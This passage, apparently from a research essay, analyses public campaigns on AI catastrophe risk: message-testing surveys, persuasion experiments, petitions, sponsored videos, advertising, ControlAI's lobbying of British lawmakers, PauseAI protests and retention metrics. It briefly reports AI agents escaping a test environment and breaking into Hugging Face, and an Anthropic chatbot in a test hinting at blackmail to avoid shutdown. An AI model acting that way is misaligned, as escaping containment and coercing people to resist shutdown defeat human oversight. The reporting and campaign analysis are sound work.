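| Nuclear freeze, 1982–83 | A mutual, verifiable halt | Local groups across the country | Leading senators and a House majority | A non-binding House vote and a disputed influence on arms control |

ACT for ALS had by far the smallest audience of the four and produced the most binding result. That supports Kingdon's advice to have a proposal ready, but the act's supporters were also asking for something much easier to grant. The act has cost about $70 million a year, and hardly anyone had a reason to fight it. The freeze had a clear demand, a large membership and powerful allies, but failed because the president and most of the Senate opposed it.

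The freeze campaign's success also made its opponents work harder, because a movement within two votes of a House majority threatened the administration's weapons budget. In late 1982 Reagan suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the freeze's sincere supporters. In March 1983 he urged evangelical Christians to oppose it, in the speech that called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Two weeks later he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a defence against missiles. Historians dispute how far he meant it as an answer to the freeze, but it gave people frightened of nuclear war something else to support and let him promise safety without accepting the movement's demand.

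## Why AI catastrophe is a harder cause for a mass campaign

A campaign about AI catastrophe has powerful opponents, as the nuclear freeze campaign did. The Ice Bucket Challenge and Team Trees had no such opponents, and an AI campaign also lacks most of what made those two charity drives easy to join.

| | ALS | Tree planting | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Patients and their families | None, but anyone can picture a bare hillside | None so far |
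| Agreement that the cause is good | Almost everyone | Almost everyone | A majority, with a large minority against |
| What a small gift buys | A tiny part of a research budget | One tree per dollar | Nothing anyone can count |
| Act tied to the cause | No, a bucket of water | Yes, the gift pays for planting | Yes, but usually a political one, such as a petition |
| Organised opponents | None | Hardly any | Companies and investors who oppose regulation |
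| Finish line | A cure, perhaps decades away | 20 million trees | None |

### Victims and agreement

Charities show donors one patient or one child because they expect one person's story to move donors more than statistics do. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published the best-known test of this idea in 2007. They paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then gave them an appeal for food aid. People who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14.

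A later meta-analysis of 41 comparisons found only a very small average effect (a correlation of 0.05), and a replication with about 1,000 people found no clear difference. Having no victims to show probably handicaps an AI campaign, but nobody knows by how much.

Present-day AI does have identifiable victims. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, and Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues show that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and an international summit on AI safety, then rose in August 2025 as the news covered Raine's death. But a parent who reads about Raine may want safer chatbots without thinking about humans losing control of AI.

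A nominee loses face by refusing only if nearly everyone watching approves of the cause. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems were more important, often climate change. These people, about 9% of all respondents, might object less to the cause itself than to the priority it is given.

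### Gifts, acts, opponents and endings

A donor can't see what a gift to reduce AI risk achieves. Suppose $100 million of campaigning lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Each $5 would then account for a reduction of one in 20 billion. With 8 billion people alive, that is 0.4 lives saved on average, a very high return on $5. But nobody could check whether the gift had this effect, and a counter on a website couldn't show it.

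The Ice Bucket Challenge spread even though pouring water over your head has nothing to do with ALS. The lack of connection made it easy to leave the disease out of the videos. An equally silly dare about AI might spread just as widely, but it would teach viewers nothing about the danger and could make it look like a joke. Signing a petition or phoning a legislator fits the cause better but is much less fun to watch.

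Unlike the Ice Bucket Challenge, a mass campaign about AI catastrophe would face funded opponents. Trippenbach and colleagues point to new political action committees, which spend money to elect legislators who won't regulate AI. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, nearly as much as the Ice Bucket Challenge raised for the ALS Association. Some opponents also argue in public. In *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng writes of the extinction argument that "fortunately our community beat it back".

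Informal polls suggest that counterarguments can greatly affect whether warnings about AI persuade people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how two researchers asked members of the American public how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or something close to it, showed them an argument for the danger, and asked again. In the first round, which included counterarguments below each argument, estimates fell in 21 of 40 responses and rose in 7. In a later round of 500 people without counterarguments, 20% of estimates rose, 15% fell, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. The first round was tiny and the organisers call the whole exercise scrappy, but the difference is relevant because most experiments on AI warnings leave out the counterarguments people would hear during a real campaign.

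An AI campaign could also never declare that it had won. If no catastrophe happens by 2035, one could still happen in 2036, and a quiet year looks the same whether campaigners prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one. Campaigners can set nearer targets, such as passing a particular bill, but Team Trees shows that supporters may leave once they have reached the target.

### Eighteen messages, ranked

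If people won't mobilise around extinction, they may mobilise around a more immediate concern. Trippenbach and colleagues tested this on 20 and 21 October 2025 with an online survey of 1,063 Americans, weighted to match the population by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

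Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), stops people from giving every message a high mark, which they often do when they rate messages one at a time. Each person saw each message about three times, and the survey produced nearly 16,000 pairs of choices.

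Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Scores for the children theme were the most consistent, so the exact wording mattered less than for any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

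The abstract overstates the result by saying that existential risk did worst "across all demographics". According to the body of the paper, the theme came last or second-last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking also counts less against messages about catastrophic risk as a whole than against those about extinction. Messages about weapons of mass destruction beat those about inequality, and an AI-designed pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people would be a catastrophe by most definitions. Respondents may be put off less by the scale of a disaster than by being unable to picture anybody causing it.

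*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports similar evidence from a randomised trial. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction did the least to increase people's willingness to act, scoring 14 out of 100.

### What last place can't show

MaxDiff ranks messages against each other. A simple way to score a message is:

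**score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown**

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages average zero however persuasive the messages are. The scores rank the messages against each other but don't measure how well any of them works. Suppose a jobs message gets 9 readers in 100 to sign a petition and an extinction message gets 6. Most people who see both may well prefer the jobs message, so the extinction message could look like a failure even though it produced two-thirds as many signatures.

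An average can also hide a small group with strong feelings. If a jobs message made 60 people in 100 slightly more willing to sign something, while an extinction message had no effect on 95 but turned the other 5 into weekly volunteers, the jobs message would easily win a test like this one. The extinction message could still be the better choice for a group that needs organisers. Trippenbach and colleagues are an example of people who respond this strongly. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and their colleagues to act, and they suspect that such people are unusual.

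Respondents judged what would make them act but didn't sign or send anything, and people aren't always good at judging this. The AI Impacts polls included a dummy argument that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Those polled found it the third most compelling reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the danger.

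Each theme was also represented by only three messages. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, was the main reason the mental health average was low. Without it, the theme scored about zero, in the middle of the table. With better-written messages, extinction might have scored higher, or jobs lower.

Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The others work at a campaign agency and a think tank. They want governments to reduce extinction risk, so they had no obvious reason to hope the extinction theme would fail. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in its surveys that June, and the test supported the strategy Seismic was recommending.

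Low scores don't mean that people reject the idea, either. In the same month, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The test also came eleven months before the viral warnings of September 2026. After those warnings, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another poll in which most respondents were worried.

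Few people think of AI as a likely cause of human extinction unless someone brings it up. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to wipe out humanity within a century, and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. When a 2023 YouGov poll offered a list, 17% picked AI or robots. By contrast, more people named climate change unprompted (58%) than chose it from the list (38%). People may have found AI plausible once they saw it written down, or they may have worried about looking silly if they raised it themselves.

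### Fear of death, fast growth and personal experience

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail, but admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

One possible explanation for why messages about extinction did badly is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, people who have just thought about dying defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs more fiercely, so a slogan like "everyone dies" would lead them to dismiss whoever is saying it. In 2022, a project involving 21 laboratories failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic results, though some supporters dispute how the project analysed its data. The explanation also fits the message test badly, because the public responded more strongly to stories about teenagers' suicides, which are also about death, than to anything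 else about AI. Perhaps people avoid only thoughts of their own death, but then messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done as badly as messages about extinction, and they did better.

Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, is better supported by evidence. If something doubles every six months, it will be 1,024 times as large after five years. A person who assumes it will keep growing by the same amount as in the first six months would expect it to be only 11 times as large. The bias could well explain why forecasts of AI systems that rapidly improve themselves sound absurd to many people. It can't easily explain why people worry more about losing jobs to AI than about extinction, because anyone who underestimates how fast AI is improving should underestimate the threat to their job too.

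Correcting the timeline may not help much anyway. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Menon and Zhang told American adults that human-level AI could arrive within a few years. Participants then expected automation somewhat sooner, but their views on policy hardly changed. This counts against both the jobs strategy and the theory about growth.

The self-reference effect is the most convincing of the three. People remember information better when they can connect it to themselves, and everyone has been a child and almost everyone has had a job, while nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But the original experiments tested memory, not actions like signing a petition. Some of the survey results also don't fit a narrow version of the idea. People aged 65 and over responded especially strongly to messages about jobs, although many of them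 must be retired, and people without children ranked the children theme second. They may have been thinking of their families, or of children in general. Being able to imagine the harm happening to somebody seems to help, whether or not it could happen to you.

### Experiments in which warnings worked

Extinction warnings usually have some effect when researchers compare them with no message. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence. It reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, with predictions registered in advance. Participants saw five news headlines with short summaries, about extinction, AI's present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none.

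Extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about a quarter of readers each moving up one point. The evidence for an effect was weaker on a ten-point scale.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, as many critics of AI safety groups believe. They found no consistent effect. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a larger experiment a few weeks later found no such drop. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these results don't show how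 talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a ministry could assign all its AI specialists to the wrong problem even if no voter had changed their mind.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on these dangers, measured a larger change. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes its surveys of 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten groups of 50. Each group saw one video or article, such as a CNN report featuring Stephen Hawking or a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. On average, participants put the chance of human extinction from AI within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards. Videos worked better than articles.

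The study had no control group, and anyone who watches a video called "We are all going to die" and then gets the same question again can guess what answer the researchers want. The video's real effect is therefore probably smaller than the 6.8-point rise. One commenter also warned that people on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, are more liberal and better educated than the public.

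In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether they had become more afraid of losing control of AI, which is the belief campaigners most need to change. This suggests that even a longer reading session may not get the main point across.

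Newcomers seem to be the easiest to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put common objections to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the existential risk from AI if companies carry on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

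| How much people had heard about the subject | Number | Raised their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | −4 points |

These people had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about extinction, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. The groups are also small, and the fall among experts comes from two people. But the pattern is plausible, and it favours mass campaigns, which mostly reach people who haven't heard the argument.

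Asking people directly whether their views have changed produces even higher estimates. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of participants said that a three-minute article had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. But the Edinburgh film audience showed that people don't reliably report how their own views have changed.

Researchers measured all of these changes within minutes or hours of the message. As of 2026, no published experiment on AI-risk messages seems to have questioned the same people again weeks later. Otto cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect lasts, which would leave 3.4 of the 6.8 points. If the effect faded like that of *The Age of Stupid*, less than one point would be left after 15 months.

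### A real incident

Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, may have found a way to make catastrophe easier to imagine. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each sentence as they hear it.

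Both rounds started with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. The AI Impacts polls had a similar result, with the argument from expert opinion doing worst.

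In the August round, Engagious used an account of how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, instead of the three executives. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer saw warnings about catastrophic risks as scaremongering.

Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, adding a passage that acknowledged how much the subject sounds like Hollywood, so the incident may not be the only reason for the result. Focus groups are also too small to represent the wider public. Still, the result fits the idea that people need an example. It also suggests that campaigners depend on events they can't schedule, as Kingdon's advocates do when they wait for a policy window.

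### Jobs and children, or extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with jobs and children. They expect that enough anger about everyday harms would push politicians to pass laws that are useful beyond those harms, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for damage. Their model is environmental policy, where worries about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually merged into one agenda.

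Others reach a similar conclusion on political grounds. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may need a broader base to achieve its goals. The writer Jasmine Sun complains in *AI populism's warning shots*, on jasmi.news, that safety advocates spent years on existential risk and neglected mental health and jobs. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes sending organisers to unions, churches and town halls to look for shared goals, such as preventing a few companies from gaining too much power.

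*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses Hoes and Gilardi's results to argue that one fear about AI doesn't crowd out another. That is good news for a coalition, but the jobs-first strategy also requires worry about present harms to lead people to worry about catastrophe, or at least to support laws that would prevent one. In the first Engagious round, conservatives heard about jobs and children first and still found catastrophe implausible.

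The main objection is that campaigners could win their demands without reducing the catastrophic risk. An age limit on chatbots would protect some teenagers, but neither it nor retraining for office workers would do anything about a system that escapes human control. Even safety testing helps only if it covers the right dangers. A test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm won't show whether it can help someone design a pathogen, and a rule about products on sale may not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. Liability is a poor remedy for extinction because nobody would be left to sue. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that their approach could stall at such shallow measures, which might calm the public without making governments any better at controlling AI.

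A broad movement may also pick its own goals. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warns that the field is "summoning spirits it cannot control". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of a proposed data centre and researchers who worry about superintelligence have little in common so far. The neighbours would count it a victory if the company built the data centre in another state. Introducing an interview with Sun, Qureshi says the safety community itself is split over whether such concerns distract from the biggest risks.

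The jobs strategy also has a practical weakness. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely thought of AI's threat to them as a political matter, and saw retraining as their own responsibility. Together with the experiment by Menon and Zhang, this suggests that jobs, the top-scoring theme, may produce fewer phone calls than its score implies. Children look like the safer theme because people in both parties already expect the government to protect them.

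Campaigners could also ask for laws that address catastrophic risk but give other reasons for supporting them. Participants in the first Engagious round supported six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a way to switch systems off in a crisis, all of which are directly relevant to catastrophic risk. A parent angry about chatbots might sign a petition for all three.

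The trouble would come later, when legislators bargain. Suppose a senator has 10,000 letters from parents about a bill that would restrict chatbots for children and force companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities. Industry lobbyists offer to stop fighting the bill if she drops the testing. She can accept, keep the chatbot restrictions the parents wrote about, and get their thanks. Only voters who were already worried about catastrophe would notice that the testing requirement was gone.

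## What campaigns on AI risk have achieved

Several organisations are trying to make voters attentive enough to notice a missing testing requirement, while others appeal directly to legislators. Both groups rarely publish what their campaigns cost, and they count signatures, views and messages far more often than they measure opinions.

### Open letters and petitions

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No company paused. The extinction statement followed in May and made no specific demand, which probably made it easier for company executives to sign. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, partly credits the publicity for the British government's AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order on AI. Both came within months, but ChatGPT had also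 drawn governments' attention to AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement with a stronger demand, a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute announced more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October, and the total had passed 50,000 by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Five Nobel laureates signed, as did politicians from the left and the right. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* also quotes Prince Harry.

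Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through 2025, despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. Their paper came out less than three weeks after the superintelligence statement, so it is a poor test of that statement's effect. Worried people may also have searched for other phrases, such as "is AI dangerous".

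People may worry about AI without searching for it. In polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of respondents were concerned about losing control of AI. That share had held steady, so there is no sign that the letters raised it. The issue's salience was also low. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

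The AI company employees who called in July 2026 for a way to slow development picked a better moment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says momentum for a slowdown had reached a "historic tipping point", but attributes it to that summer's unsettling leaps in what AI could do. The employees may have benefited from that momentum more than they created it.

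Two petitions now ask the general public to sign. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) seeks one million names worldwide. A million American names would average about 2,300 for each member of the House of Representatives, enough for an office to notice, but not all of Ekō's signers will be American. According to Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, the Center for AI Safety will deliver that petition's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. Neither sign-up page shows a running total, so visitors can't see their own signature bring the target closer, as Team Trees donors could with their donations.

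### Sponsored videos

Paying a popular creator is a much faster way to find viewers than starting a channel. ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. But Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

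Other groups train or fund creators. The Future of Life Institute had supported 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship brought together about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their posts during that time to be about AI's impact on society, which could mean either job losses or extinction.

The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the threat from superhuman AI, had 5.8 million YouTube views by the same month. Trailer views don't measure how many people saw the film, and the climate documentaries are a reason to doubt that even a large audience would stay worried.

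A video's view count can also depend on things that have little to do with its message, such as the wording of its title. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about a test in which one of Anthropic's chatbots hinted that it might use blackmail to stop people from switching it off. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views.

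### What a minute of attention costs

Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to work out how much attention funders get for their money. Their measure is:

**adjusted minutes per dollar = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment ÷ cost**

The last three terms before the cost are weights the user chooses. "Audience" is how influential the viewers are. "Fidelity" is how well a video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. "Alignment" is how closely the message matches what the user wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1.

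Chen and Abramovitch put Miles's costs at $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million. They assumed that people watch 33% of a video on average, which gave 31.6 million minutes of viewing, or about 32 minutes per dollar. They gave his audience a weight of 12 because some people working in AI safety had told them his videos were part of why they work in the field. The other two weights were 1, so the total came to about 380 weighted minutes per dollar.

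Good channels generally get 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. An advertisement during the Super Bowl, the American football final, gets about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 with a weight of 3 for its mostly American audience. Miles therefore gets about 16 times as many minutes per dollar as the Super Bowl with the weights, but only about 4 times as many without them.

The data are also unreliable. One creator replied that Chen and Abramovitch had overstated the cost of the work threefold and undercounted the minutes about tenfold, so the score should have been 389 instead of 18. The creator also reported that viewers watched 12% of the channel's most popular podcasts, compared with the assumed 33%, and warned that some podcasters buy views through advertising. Chen also has an interest in the result because his funding platform, Manifund, raises money for such videos.

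Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* cites about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar to promote three months of paid work for twenty creators. At that rate, giving every American adult a three-minute explanation would cost less than $7 million. But the figure is an average for people who chose to watch. Reaching people who don't want a video about AI would cost far more, and some would never watch, however much was spent.

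Viewer minutes don't measure how many people changed their minds. A fan who watches 50 videos adds as many minutes as 50 newcomers who watch one each, although the survey at Soares' Harvard talk suggests that newcomers are easier to persuade. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* also calls viewer minutes the wrong measure for anyone who wants people to act.

If each viewer watches for three minutes, a viewer costs about 9 cents at Miles' unweighted rate of 32 minutes per dollar. If one viewer in 100 becomes concerned and stays concerned, the campaign pays about $9 per person persuaded. If only one in 10,000 does, it pays more than $900. Someone would have to survey viewers and a comparison group months later to find out which figure is closer to the truth.

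### Advertising

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute began an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. It promised an initial six- or seven-figure sum for each of five states, according to its *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026): Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Several of these states were considering new AI laws. The total could reach $8 million, according to the institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026).

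That would have paid for less than three weeks of heavy advertising at the rate the Texas governor's campaign paid in 2006. The effect of those advertisements disappeared within a week, so advertising could work just before a state legislature votes but might achieve nothing six months earlier.

In November 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took a blunter approach and worked with the agency Don't Panic to make a video about the threat from superintelligence. It planned to show the video in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York. The institute's chief executive said the public had never agreed to the risks.

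rcc, who complained that the video neither defines superintelligence nor links it to extinction, also thought its emotional appeal was aimed at the wrong target. The video makes viewers feel that human extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, and then asks them to oppose superintelligence. An unconvinced viewer has to visit the website to find the argument, and has been given little reason to go there.

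Caleb Biddulph, the forum user who thought the idea was already familiar from films like *The Terminator*, added that many people respond better when emotion comes before arguments. rcc agreed about the order but doubted that people connect the Terminator with the clumsy helpdesk chatbots they know. Seth Herd argued that almost any advertising is better than none, because its absence suggests that few people really care.

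Herd and rcc may be right about different viewers. People who have already heard the argument may need only a reminder, or a sign that others take it seriously, while people who haven't are unlikely to work out the missing steps on their own. The institute could find out how many viewers are in each group by choosing the cinemas at random and surveying people nearby a month later.

### Messages to legislators

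ControlAI's *How You Can Help* offers supporters forms for emailing, writing to or calling their elected representatives about the risk of extinction from AI, and estimates that this takes one to three minutes. ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used its tools to send over 160,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2026.

ControlAI's most visible result is a list of British lawmakers who support its campaign. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Supporters in Britain had sent more than 10,000 emails, but these probably won over only five to ten of the 125, or at least 1,000 emails for each signature. Meanwhile, about three staff members had held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a briefing.

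The emails may have had effects that this count doesn't include, such as persuading a politician to accept a meeting. But ControlAI's biggest success came mostly from professional lobbying, which doesn't need a viral audience.

lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and counts some of its staff among its founders and members. The article declares this conflict of interest and calls the campaign one of the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British politics. The claim about speed holds up well against the eight campaigns it uses for comparison. The claim about resources is weaker. Three people working for 16 months is four years of work, so ControlAI gained about 31 signatures per staff-year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won over 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years with one or two parliamentary staff, or 22 to 45 per staff-year.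 Zero Hour had many volunteers and a much more familiar cause, though, so matching its rate is still impressive.

The lawmakers signed a statement milder than ControlAI's own position. In it, they note that Nobel laureates, scientists and company executives consider reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which a lawmaker can accept without sharing that view. They also say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI, but don't ask for a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among the supporters.

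Some supporters have gone further and secured two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not considered it by early May. In July, Baroness Luciana Berger was leading ControlAI's push to have AI formally recognised as a security threat (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Out-Law News also describes a proposal by British lawmakers to ban the development of superintelligent AI.

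None of this has become law yet, and ControlAI has little access to the ministers who control the government's legislation. lgonza counted 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Only about 47 of the 650 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by May.

The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth began in 2005, was the only comparison campaign to win a major new law, and it relied heavily on public pressure. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined a coalition. Britain passed its Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. ControlAI's British supporters had sent about a twentieth as many messages, so its poor return on emails may be due more to their small number than to emails being ineffective. But the Big Ask also had 120 to 150 staff, and most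 MPs already accepted that climate change was real.

### Protests and volunteer groups

PauseAI's *Take action* asks people to join local groups, write to politicians, lobby, donate and protest. The group wants a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. In early 2025 an organiser wrote that the group's San Francisco protests had stayed at about 25 to 40 people, although it was holding protests in more places.

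The figure comes from a discussion under *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, an essay arguing that PauseAI started protesting too early. In its model of how protests grow, some people will turn up even if nobody else does, and others come only once enough people are already there. If 30 people in a city will protest regardless, and every other sympathiser wants to see at least 50 there first, attendance will stay at 30 however often they protest. But if 20 of the others would join a crowd of 30, the next protest draws 50, and then everyone else joins.

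On this view, PauseAI should first make more people aware of the danger, because otherwise many will first hear about it from what looks like a fringe group. The organiser replied that small protests are the only way to get big ones. Another commenter disagreed, citing the protests against a US internet piracy bill and against a new railway station in Stuttgart, which he remembered as large almost from the start. Someone else pointed out that Stuttgart already had a long tradition of environmental protest, so the organisers there could call on people who had protested before.

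The San Francisco numbers fit the essay's model, but poor recruiting could also explain them. They also can't show whether small protests put anyone off, and they predate the events of 2026, which may have changed how many people would come.

Humans in Control (2026) puts less emphasis on crowds. Its paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams, a structure organisers call a snowflake model. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, became executive director in August 2026. The organisation planned a day of local presentations for 14 November and wants volunteers who can give time regularly. Recruiting this way is much slower than a viral challenge, but volunteers whose teams are expecting them have a reason to return that petition signers lack.

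### Nominations and small donors

None of these campaigns spreads by nomination. Team Human comes closest, and its creators ask their audiences to sign but not to name anyone else. Ekō's page has buttons for sharing the petition on WhatsApp and other services, so it is easy to pass on, but the people who receive it can easily ignore it. Someone may have tried an AI-risk challenge on a small scale, but none has come close to the reach of the Ice Bucket Challenge.

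None of these campaigns resembles Team Trees, which made a mass appeal for small gifts toward a public target. PauseAI and Humans in Control make ordinary appeals to supporters. PauseAI accepts donations, and Humans in Control asks for small recurring ones, partly so that it depends on a broader group of donors.

Even a creator with a sizeable audience may struggle to raise money. A former communications director of PauseAI asked on Manifund for a year's salary to make videos about extinction risk. His posts had received 372,000 views on Instagram, 23,000 on YouTube and 21,000 on TikTok in the previous month, but he had raised nothing and had been living on savings for about three months. He may have hardly asked his viewers for money, so this doesn't show whether they would give. He worried that viral clips that don't mention a solution could leave people feeling defeated.

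### How many people come back

The number these groups most need is the share of people who act a second time, and none of their reports gives it.

| Campaign | Act | People who took part | Evidence of a second act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Sign once | More than 50,000 | None from signatures alone |
| ControlAI's message tools | Write to or call lawmakers | More than 30,000 | About 5.3 messages per person, but no return rate |
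| MicroCommit | Five-minute weekly tasks | More than 1,500 users | About 5.7 requests reviewed per user, but no return rate |
| PauseAI in San Francisco | Attend a protest | 25 to 40 each time | Steady attendance, but not necessarily the same people |
| Humans in Control | Volunteer regularly | Teams still forming | Too early to tell, by its own account |

ControlAI's average of 5.3 messages per person does not show how many people came back to send more. An American who writes to two senators and one representative in a single sitting has already sent three. If 29,000 people did that once and never returned, the other 1,000 would have to be very committed, sending 73 messages each, to bring the total to 160,000. The total would be about the same if everyone had come back once and sent two or three messages each time, which would be almost perfect retention.

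MicroCommit was designed to encourage repeated action by sending users small tasks each week. Torchbearer Community's *Our impact* reports more than 1,500 users and 8,500 requests reviewed. These totals don't show how many users kept participating. Most could have reviewed five or six requests, or about 160 could have reviewed one every week for a year while the rest left immediately. The totals also don't show how many requests users carried out.

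ControlAI could probably work out its return rate in an afternoon, because it already counts people and messages. It would need to count how many of the people who first wrote to a lawmaker in, say, June 2025 wrote again on a different day at least six months later. It could also learn whether reminders help by sending them to a random half of its mailing list, which has more than 200,000 subscribers.

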